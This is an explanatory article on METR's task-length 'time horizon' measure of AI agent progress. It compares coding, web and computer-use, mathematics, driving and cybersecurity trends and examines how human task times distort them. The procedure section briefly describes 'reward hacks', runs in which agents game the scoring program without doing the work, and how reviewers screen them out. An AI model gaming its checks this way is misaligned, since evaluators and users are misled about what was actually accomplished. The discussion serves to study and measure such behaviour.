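# Comparing AI progress curves across domains: task length, coding agents and web-browsing agents

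## How task length became a measure of AI progress

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, open files, visit web pages, look at the result and try again. One widely shared measure of agents' abilities is the length of the tasks they complete, based on how long a skilled person needs to do the same work. Evaluators call this length a time horizon. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and plotting the 50% horizons of successive models against their release dates gives a curve of AI progress. Researchers first drew this curve for software tasks and have since drawn others for web browsing, computer use, mathematics, driving and office work.

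The method comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure intended to outlast individual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a score. The paper describes several problems with relying on these scores. Many benchmarks consist of artificial problems. Some designers deliberately keep the problems that current models fail, which biases any comparison with people. Models also now go from very low to near-perfect scores so fast that no single benchmark can measure both GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from early 2025. The time a person needs for a task has no such ceiling. It can range from seconds to years on one scale, in units that readers already understand.

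METR contributed the data, but the idea of measuring AI by task length and the statistics behind it came from earlier work. Richard Ngo had proposed rating AI systems by how long tasks take humans, and Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra had discussed similar concepts. The statistics come from item response theory, the part of psychology that places test-takers' ability and the difficulty of test questions on one scale.

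### The procedure

Kwa and colleagues first collected 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97, mostly software work that takes a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. The team wrote the other 66, which are single steps of one to 30 seconds, short enough to show differences among the weak models released before 2023. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every task.

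To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. According to a review of the paper on emptysqua.re, participants earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which suits a scale where doublings matter more than differences in minutes. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is one hour (the square root of 30 × 120 minutes), while the ordinary average is 75 minutes.

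Two features of these human task times affect any measure based on them. The times for 21 of the HCAST tasks are researchers' estimates, because the team had no timed attempt to use. And in the collections of longer tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, so the recorded times describe the people who succeeded.

The team then ran each agent about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what a human achieved. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a later practice of running each agent six times per task, then searching for "reward hacks", runs in which the agent games the scoring program without doing the work. Human reviewers check the suspicious runs.

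At this point each agent has a success rate on every task, and every task has a human time. Success falls as human time rises. The fourth step is to put a smooth curve through that decline, and METR uses the logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from nearly certain success on very short tasks to nearly certain failure on very long ones. The formula is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, positive values mean better than even and negative values worse. With *p* for the probability of success, *t* for the task's human time and *h* for the agent's 50% horizon:

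$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \cdot \log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

For each agent, the fit estimates *h* and the success slope β, which is the drop in the agent's log-odds of success with each doubling of human time.

An agent with a 60-minute horizon and a β of 0.6 has log-odds of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on a 15-minute task, because the task is two halvings shorter than the horizon. Its probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 0.77, so it fails almost a quarter of the time. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the probability of success is 0.23. By the same formula, the agent's 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes.

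The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. METR plots this horizon at the date the developer first announced the model, on a vertical axis where each equal step multiplies the horizon by the same amount. The progress trend is a straight line through successive leading models.

The time a task takes a person is a rough guide to how difficult it is for an agent. METR reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when it examined this question. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore falls somewhere between an even chance on every task of that length and certain success on half of them with certain failure on the others.

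### Two slopes

People use the word "slope" for two different quantities in this work, and Kwa and colleagues add to the confusion by using β in both equations.

The success slope, β, describes how steeply an agent's probability of success falls, at a given moment, as tasks take humans longer. If β is large, the agent is dependable on tasks somewhat shorter than its horizon and nearly useless on tasks somewhat longer. If β is small, success declines gradually, so the agent fails some short tasks and completes some long ones.

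The doubling time belongs to a series of agents. Here the calendar runs along the bottom, the 50% horizon runs up the side, and the line goes up. If the best horizon is *h*₀ today and the doubling time is *D*, the trend puts it at

$$h = h_0 \cdot 2^{\,m/D}$$

after *m* months, with *D* in months too. No β appears in the equation. In moving from the first chart to the second, an agent's entire success curve shrinks to a single dot, the place where it crosses 50%, and the steepness of the curve drops out.

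A second agent could also have a 60-minute horizon but a β of 0.3. Both agents would appear at the same point on the progress chart, but on 15-minute tasks the second would succeed 65% of the time and the first 77%. If each agent's successors doubled their horizon every seven months and kept the same β, their progress trends would be identical too. After 28 months, or four doublings, the success rate on a four-hour task would have risen from 23% to 77% for the first line of agents and from 35% to 65% for the second. Nobody could predict this difference from the trend chart alone, or the rate of improvement from today's success curves alone. Forecasting an agent's success rate on a particular task requires the horizon, the doubling time, β, and some reason to think that β will stay constant.

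### The record for software tasks

GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. By March 2025, when METR first published the method, the best model's horizon was about an hour, and that figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A revised version of the paper added OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of around 110 minutes, and put the doubling time at 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). o3 was well above the long-run trend, which Kwa and colleagues took as a sign that progress might have been faster in 2024 and early 2025.

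In January 2026 METR released an enlarged test, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports what changed. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, among them these:

| Model | 50% horizon, old suite (minutes) | 50% horizon, new suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
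| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend line got steeper. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The fall in doubling time from the original seven months to 131 days is partly due to the choice of starting date, because the old suite already gave 165 days for models since 2023. The rest of the fall, from 165 to 131 days, came mostly from the change of tasks. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Comparing seven months with 131 days therefore overstates how much progress sped up. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR had not re-tested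 the earliest models and reused their old estimates.

The individual estimates are much less certain than the slope of the trend. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes had a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The estimate for the next model, a month later, was even less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and says she does not take the specific number literally. The suite was running out of tasks the model could not do. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks rated above eight hours. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks. By May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that suite.

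The slope of the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, the models share the same errors. If the suite's tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high together, and on a logarithmic axis the whole line shifts up without tilting. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this with a reanalysis that treats the human times as uncertain rather than exact. An error in those times as large as the usual spread between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test for bias in how METR assigned the tasks. If harder tasks went to stronger people, the human times for easy and hard tasks would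 not be comparable, and that could tilt the line.

METR released its next suite, with far longer tasks than the old one, on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A seven-month doubling from one hour in March 2025 would have brought the best models to about seven hours by that date. The 2025 paper extrapolated its own trend and projected that models would reach a month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would go from 27 hours to 167 around September 2027.

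The 27 hours need some care, because they come from a different set of tasks than the earlier figures. Cotra's forecasts show the difficulty. In January 2026 her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought that far too low and expected more than 100, on tasks like those in the suite of that time. The November figure looks like a win for the January guess, but the tasks had become harder in between, so it doesn't settle the matter. The clock is also softer than it was: Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates. (The week in that title is generous. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days.)

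The restriction to tasks with checkable answers also matters, because the update included some tasks that call for judgment and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

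A horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, so a figure like 27 hours does not mean that the AI can work by itself for 27 hours. An agent could run for a week and still have a horizon of minutes if it produced nothing good. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and often write in one go what a person writes by trial and error. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore finish a task that takes a person two hours in a fraction of that time.

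A long task, in METR's sense, is one whose later steps depend on the earlier ones, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes the next fault. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project.

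All of these numbers describe software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's follow-up work in other fields found similar exponential trends but different time horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Someone deciding whether to let an agent book travel or fill in forms on a website has far more evidence about coding agents than about web-browsing agents. The charts for both look alike, with hours and minutes on the vertical axis, release dates on the horizontal axis and a rising line. Can we learn anything about progress in web browsing from the coding curve?

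## What a minute of task length means in each domain

A minute of human time means different things on the coding and web-browsing charts, so comparing the two curves doesn't make sense. For most of its software tasks, METR timed paid professionals doing the work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other fields using existing benchmarks and published scores, with human times from whatever sources were available. A separate survey of office work, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), relied on workers for human times.

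| Tasks | Where the human time comes from |
|---|---|
| METR's software suite | Geometric mean of successful timed attempts by hired professionals; researchers' estimates for many long tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in open-source software) | Engineers' estimates, sorted into four ranges |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Recorded traces of people doing the tasks |
| OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) | Length of demonstrations, divided by the 72% human success rate |
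| AIME (a mathematics contest) | Exam time a contestant should allot to each question, divided by an estimated success rate |
| MATH (contest problems) | One researcher's own timed attempts, adjusted for that researcher's mistakes |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | The same researcher's recollection: 8, 20 or 40 minutes |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Average of two experts' time annotations |
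| Office tasks | Workers' reports |

Thomas Kwa, the METR paper's first author, supplied the times for three of these benchmarks. For MATH, Kwa built a small app and attempted problems at each of five difficulty levels, getting 24 of 28 right. The LiveCodeBench times are rough medians from Kwa's own practice for job interviews. For AIME, which Kwa had taken four times, Kwa assumed that the longest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest.

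A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that similar trends across these benchmarks prove little. The critic says that many of the times are annotators' guesses, that AI companies train hard on all of the benchmarks, and that the errors are too correlated for one chart to corroborate another. The objection about guesses is fair for the three benchmarks that rest on one person's judgment, but weaker for WebArena and OSWorld, where the times come from recordings of people at work. Recorded times don't address the objection about training, which concerns the AI's score.

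### Choices that change the number

Familiarity with the project can change a task's length more than tenfold. Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers with outside contractors on five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Fixing a missing folder took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Writing simple comments across ten files took maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor 93. AI agents failed at the commenting task in all 30 runs.

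The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At the ratios between the two groups' times, a two-hour horizon measured on contractors would correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. Contractor times were available for only four issues, but the gap is too large to ignore. A regular user of a booking site probably has a similar advantage over a first-time visitor, so it also matters whose time is measured on web tasks.

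A task's length also depends on the general skill of the person doing it. METR's contractors are experienced professionals, but the best engineers at AI companies would be faster, so using their times would make every task count as shorter. For AIME, METR pictured a contestant who scores about 10 out of 15, roughly among the top 250 in the United States. It chose that level to roughly match the people timed on other benchmarks. Times based on the very top scorers would be shorter.

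METR leaves failed human attempts out of its software task times, partly because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI. Some lacked the expertise, some seem to have got bored, and the pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to a task with better prospects. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the contractors themselves, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The team considers that figure artificially low.

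Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an extreme example. A task that takes 1 to 10 hours would get about the same recorded time as one that takes 1 to 100 hours, provided somebody finished each. The slow attempts on the second task never succeed, so they aren't included in the average.

For OSWorld, MATH and AIME, METR corrected for failed attempts by dividing the time by the human success rate. This gives the expected total time if one person after another tried the task until somebody succeeded. METR used the same rate, 72.36%, for every OSWorld task, so a one-minute demonstration counts as 83 seconds.

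The correction for success rate lengthens hard AIME questions much more than easy ones. If each of the 15 questions takes longer than the one before by the same ratio, and together they fill the three-hour exam, the shortest takes about five minutes and the longest about 24. METR's estimated success rates run from 0.98 on the first question to 0.10 on the last. Dividing each time by its success rate leaves the easiest question at about five minutes but raises the hardest to about four hours, which is longer than the exam, so the range of task lengths grows from fivefold to nearly fiftyfold. The correction is defensible, since 24 minutes understates the difficulty of a question that nine in ten strong contestants miss, but it means that AIME minutes and software minutes are calculated by different rules.

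The type of average makes less difference. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make METR's software times about 25% longer. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts the models' success better.

The last choice is whether to measure elapsed time or active time. Elapsed time includes waiting for a program to finish or a page to load, while active time counts only the person's work. The difference matters most in tasks where computers do much of the work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), for example, people worked with an AI to speed up a model-training script, with a budget of eight hours of active time.

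Task times also include time spent reading. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A recorded 10 minutes might therefore include only two and a half minutes of work on the task itself. For single-step tasks of a few seconds, the team used a separate timer that started after the general instructions, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds. Time is therefore not measured the same way across METR's own suite.

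A demonstration on a website or desktop may leave out even more time if the person worked out the steps before recording. That would make computer-use tasks look shorter relative to software tasks, and computer-use agents look worse than they are. But this could explain only part of the gap, because reading time inflates a short software task by a factor of four at most, while horizons for computer use in METR's 2025 comparison were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning.

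### Video length and pay

In all of these sources, task length is meant to estimate how long a person needs to do the task. METR also looked at two substitutes, video length and the price of a freelance job, and neither worked.

Task length is meaningful in a domain if agents do worse on supposedly longer tasks. METR measures this with the success slope β. On its software tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if more than half of the models have a β below 0.25, where a doubling multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Below that threshold, a 50% horizon has little meaning because success barely depends on length.

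Video-MME, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, fails this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in those groups are one minute and 45 minutes, β is only about 0.14. METR extended the line and found that the model would not drop below 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) long, but this does not mean that Gemini 1.5 Pro could do 17 hours of human work.

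Irrelevant footage in long videos is not the main explanation. METR tested this by running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, a benchmark whose annotations mark how much of each video a viewer needs to see. The success rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3.

METR suspects that a task's difficulty depends on the number of steps rather than the number of minutes. A question about an hour-long video is usually about as complicated as one about a minute-long video, and a person who can skip around doesn't need to watch the whole thing. A long programming task, in contrast, tends to have more places to go wrong. In web browsing, an hour of scrolling through search results and an hour of connected steps in a tax form could also be very different tasks for an agent.

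Pay's failure to predict AI success is harder to explain. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs with real prices totaling more than a million dollars. Clients should usually pay more for work that takes longer, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, had no significant correlation with the price range of the job. Nine months after METR's 2025 paper appeared, one of its main authors, writing for METR, still didn't know why. The result calls for caution in coding as much as in other fields, since these jobs look similar to the tasks on which human time predicts AI success well.

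### Driving

Driving needs a different approach because a drive has no fixed amount of work. A problem can arise at any moment, so a longer trip is more likely to include one. METR therefore measured how far Tesla's Full Self-Driving software goes, on average, before the driver takes over. The data come from a website that combines surveys with records from tracking apps.

METR converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. It counted an hour without a takeover as success on an hour-long task. If takeovers are equally likely at every moment and come every *k* minutes on average, the probability of driving for *t* minutes without one is

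$$p = e^{-t/k}$$

This falls to one half when *t* = *k* × ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. So a car that averages 60 minutes between takeovers has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes. The horizon is shorter than the average because a few long uninterrupted drives pull the average up.

For self-driving, task length is the duration of the trip. Nobody times a person separately, because a human driver and a self-driving car need about the same time for the same road. The weakness of this measure is that it depends on which trips people record. If they turn the software on only where they expect it to work well, the data will overstate the distance between takeovers. If growing confidence leads them to use it on harder roads, progress could look slower than it is.

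### What a timing error does to the trend

Some of these problems make every task too long or too short by the same factor. Others affect long tasks more than short ones, and only this kind changes the doubling time. Both fit into one formula. Let *t* be a task's true human time in minutes, and suppose that the recorded time is

$$t_{\text{rec}} = c \cdot t^{\,a}$$

With *c* = 1 and *a* = 1, the record is correct. An agent's horizon is a task length like any other, so it goes through the same distortion. If the true horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *D* months, then after *m* months the recorded horizon is

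$$h_{\text{rec}} = c \cdot \left(h_0 \cdot 2^{\,m/D}\right)^{a} = c \cdot h_0^{\,a} \cdot 2^{\,m/(D/a)}$$

The factor *c* multiplies every horizon, and the recorded doubling time is *D*/*a*.

If the true horizon grows from 16 minutes to 256 minutes in 28 months, it doubles four times, or once every seven months. If every recorded time is three times too long (*c* = 3, *a* = 1), the horizon appears to grow from 48 minutes to 768 minutes, but it still doubles every seven months.

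Now let *c* = 1 and *a* = 1.25, so that a task twice as long is recorded as 2.4 times as long. The recorded horizon starts at 16^1.25 = 32 minutes and ends at 256^1.25 = 1,024 minutes. It doubles five times in 28 months, or once every 5.6 months. The timing error alone accounts for one of those five doublings, or a fifth of the apparent speed. The error also flattens the success curve, because it divides β by *a*, so a true slope of 0.6 would appear as 0.48.

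An error in *a* affects forecasts much more than an error in *c*. Kwa and colleagues calculated this for o1, which had a 39-minute horizon. With a doubling every 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one month of work 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon delays that by only 0.6 years, but making the doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years.

SWE-bench Verified shows how large *a* can get. Its time estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, and they are given as ranges, which METR replaced with midpoints. Kwa and colleagues had contractors do six of the tasks. Tasks estimated at under 15 minutes (midpoint 3.9) took the contractors 32.9 minutes on average, and tasks estimated at one to four hours (midpoint 120 minutes) took 131.6 minutes. The measured times differ by a factor of four and the estimates by a factor of 31,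 which corresponds to an *a* of about 2.5.

This affects the weaker models most. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's horizons were 39 minutes and 51 minutes respectively. So the trend on SWE-bench Verified is steeper, with a doubling time of about 70 days, against 143 on METR's tasks for 2024 models. An *a* of 2.5 would by itself shorten the doubling time from 143 days to 58, so the timing error is big enough to explain the whole difference. The close match is partly luck, since there were only six tasks and times on the four easy ones ranged from 8 to 84 minutes.

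METR's software suite is less sensitive to this kind of error because its longest tasks are about 10,000 times the length of its shortest. If an error grows steadily across that range and reaches a factor of two at the top, *a* is only 1.08. If the same error builds up between one hour and 12 hours, *a* is 1.28. The long-run trend can therefore be sound even if a recent acceleration is partly an illusion. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this concern about progress in 2025, because most of the longer tasks had no timed human attempt.

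The estimates for those tasks can be poor. The HCAST contributor found that METR's data listed the easy version of their task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR (2026) found that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

Even random errors of this size can distort the longest task times. Tasks whose times are overestimated are more likely to end up among the longest, so METR thinks the times for most of its longest tasks are too high. To estimate the effect, it added extra noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction had little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5 but cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by roughly 25–40%. METR stresses that the method is very uncertain, but if the correction is right, recent progress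 has been slower than it appears from the uncorrected horizons.

Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. People fail most often on long tasks, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that those tasks take longer than recorded and that the estimates may understate the pace of progress. Nobody knows which of the two effects is larger.

The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler is consistent with the formula. A systematic error in *c* moved horizons by up to a factor of 2.3 but doubling times by less than 10%. Counting failed attempts likewise raised the horizons without changing the trend's slope much. Allowing for the uncertainty in human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

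No one has yet tested whether giving harder tasks to stronger people has caused an error in *a*. If so, *a* would be below 1 and true progress would be faster than the measured trend. With an *a* of 0.9, a measured doubling time of seven months would correspond to a true one of 6.3. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. The equivalent check for web browsing would need individual people's times on individual tasks, which can't be worked out from a benchmark-wide success rate like OSWorld's 72%. Even perfect times would leave another problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that software tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from two to 30 minutes.

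## Coding, web and other benchmarks on one chart

Different ways of timing people can change a horizon severalfold but can't easily produce a fiftyfold gap, so a rough chart of many domains is still informative if the differences on it are large. METR made the first systematic attempt at such a chart in July 2025, when Thomas Kwa and a co-author named Cheng compared nine benchmarks in fields from contest mathematics to driving. The best agents on their chart date from the first half of 2025, so its horizons are now out of date.

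### A horizon from a single score

METR's usual method requires data on which tasks an agent failed, but most of the published scores METR used here are a single percentage for a whole benchmark.

Some benchmarks give separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems. Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems that take people eight minutes and 50% of those that take 40 minutes. Its 50% horizon is 40 minutes. Its log-odds of success fall from 2.2 to 0 over 2.3 doublings of human time, so β is about 0.95. With more groups, or with results for individual tasks, no curve passes through every point, so METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed scores most probable (maximum likelihood).

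Multiple-choice tests need one more term, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. If *c* is now the probability of a lucky guess, the usual correction is

$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\beta \log_2(h/t)}}$$

METR set *c* to 1/*n* for questions with *n* options and to zero for free-form answers. For AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, it used 1/1,000. Under this formula, a model scores 62.5% on four-option questions whose length equals its horizon.

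A benchmark's overall score alone can't determine both *h* and β. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed β was 0.6, as on its software suite, and searched for the horizon at which the predicted average over all tasks equals the published score. The search is easy because a longer horizon always raises the predicted score.

OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop tasks, makes a good example. According to the research institute Epoch AI, its tasks take people a median of about 112 seconds, and the best agent at one point in 2025 scored 42.5%. Dividing 112 seconds by the human success rate of 72.36% gives an adjusted length of 155 seconds. If every task had that length, the calculation would take two lines:

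$$\ln\frac{0.425}{0.575} = -0.30 = 0.6 \cdot \log_2\frac{h}{155}$$

$$h = 155 \cdot 2^{-0.50} \approx 109 \text{ seconds}$$

Real tasks vary in length, so suppose instead that a third take 39 seconds, a third 155 and a third 620. A horizon of 109 seconds now predicts success rates of 71%, 42% and 18% on the three groups, for an average of 43.9%, which is slightly too high. A horizon of 90 seconds predicts 40.6%, which is too low, and 100 seconds predicts 42.4%. The horizon is therefore about 100 seconds, or one-sixtieth of the 100 minutes that METR gave for software.

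The assumed β matters little here because the score is close to 50%. In the version with a single task length, halving β to 0.3 gives a horizon of 77 seconds and doubling it to 1.2 gives 130 seconds. Scores near 0% or 100% are much less informative. An agent that scored 5% would get a horizon of about five seconds, which is far shorter than a typical OSWorld task and would depend almost entirely on the assumed curve.

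METR tested the shortcut on its own software suite, where it also had results for every task. The two methods always agreed within a factor of two, and usually within 25%.

For each trend, METR again used only successive leading models, but fitted a line of several straight segments. It calculated the doubling time from the part of the line within the benchmark's range of task lengths, leaving out the shortest and longest 2%. Many of the horizons fall outside that range, so the doubling times are closer to what the benchmarks tested than some of the horizons are.

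### The 2025 results

| Benchmarks | 50% horizon of the best models, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months since 2024 |
| Competitive programming, contest mathematics, science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| WebArena and OSWorld (computer use) | 40 to 100 times shorter than software and reasoning | Similar to software and reasoning |
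| Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Roughly similar to software in a preliminary chart | About 20 months |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | No meaningful horizon | None |

METR had worried that its software result might be specific to its own tasks. The comparison made that less likely, because software was in the middle of a cluster that included mathematics and science. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

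METR described computer use as about two years behind the other fields. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, which is 23 months at four months per doubling. The gap would stay at two years as long as both lines kept the same slope. On a linear axis, the horizons would still move further apart, because each doubling adds more minutes to the longer one.

Inaccurate clicking may explain why computer-use agents were so far behind. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined, often when the agent had a sound plan. However, METR doubted that this could explain WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure as text and don't have to find a button by sight. *Cross-domain time horizon*, which presented the preliminary chart, offered a different guess, that models are good at absorbing a lot of information but bad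 at acting coherently. A commenter there thought poor vision and mouse control were the likelier cause. Better clicking would quickly close a gap caused by poor clicking, but it wouldn't help a web-browsing agent that loses track of what it is doing.

The estimate of 40 to 100 times describes agents that are now outdated. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a robotics survey from November 2026, still repeats it in the present tense, although the computer-use scores behind it are from about March 2025.

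### Strong and weak evidence in the comparison

The similarity between software, mathematics and science has the best support. It appears across several benchmarks with different sources of human time, and for some of them a single organization ran all the models in the same way. The exact figure for any one benchmark is less certain, and some figures changed between the preliminary and final charts. In the preliminary version, mathematics horizons grew about 50-fold in a year, doubling every 2.1 months, and Tesla's grew sixfold in three years, doubling every 14 months. In the final version, the doubling times were about three months for mathematics and 20 months for Tesla. An early unit-conversion error also gave one model a horizon of 5,000 minutes on video questions instead of about 80.

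There is much less evidence on computer use. METR had one benchmark in which agents work from images of the screen and one in which they read the page as text. Neither had scores by task or difficulty group, so METR had to assume β for both. It also had too few domains with very short horizons to tell whether they tend to catch up or stagnate. The claim that computer use was improving at the same rate as coding is therefore less well supported than the claim that it was behind.

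On leaderboards that mix different agent software, a better program can also look like a better model. Each entry combines a model with a program that gives it tools, manages its attempts and may let it try again. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect. On its mathematics problems, GPT-5 had a horizon of 0.56 hours by itself and 1.44 hours inside a more elaborate solving program, while the horizon of xAI's Grok 4 Fast went from 0.32 hours to 1.73. The comparison isn't controlled, since some of the programs told the model whether an answer was right and let it try again. But Grok 4 Fast's 5.4-fold increase equals almost ten months of progress at four months per doubling. METR also dated each entry by the release of its main model, so an agent program written later counts as progress at the earlier date.

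Missing models can distort a trend too. The earliest model on the LiveCodeBench leaderboard was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of its family, and METR thought the larger Claude 3 Opus would have done much better. If so, the trend line starts too low and rises too steeply.

The self-driving trend uses data only from Tesla, which is probably not the leading company. METR considered Waymo far ahead but couldn't include it, because Waymo doesn't publish the data on human takeovers that the method needs. The preliminary post mentions a Waymo claim of 17,000 miles per takeover, which would mean a 50% horizon of almost 400 hours at 30 miles per hour, but says the number can't be trusted without a precise definition. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes Tesla's software and may not describe automated driving in general.

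The benchmarks probably overrepresent areas where AI is improving quickly. People tend to build benchmarks for skills that models are about to improve at, and they need tasks that are cheap to run and score. Such tasks are also easy to train on with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and is rewarded for each success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work. METR's chart has almost nothing on management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

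Progress in a single domain can be misleading. Epoch AI describes a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess engines of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days. Converting chess ratings to human time is speculative, but nobody could have used those engines to forecast when AI would write software.

### Horizons in other fields since 2025

Researchers have since applied METR's method most often to offensive cybersecurity (breaking into computer systems). Peters (2025) used five existing benchmarks in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. The research firm Lyptus published a study in 2026, which The Decoder summarizes in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The British government's AI Security Institute measures an 80% horizon on its own set of tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability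 advancing?* In mathematics, Holmes and Schmitt used 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs.

| Study | Tasks and human time | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, cybersecurity | Five benchmarks, 0.5 seconds to 25 hours; expert estimates, many anchored on the fastest contest times | 6 minutes at 50% (mid-2025) | About 5 months |
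| Lyptus, cybersecurity | Testing with ten security professionals | About 3 hours at 50% (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex) | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 since 2024 |
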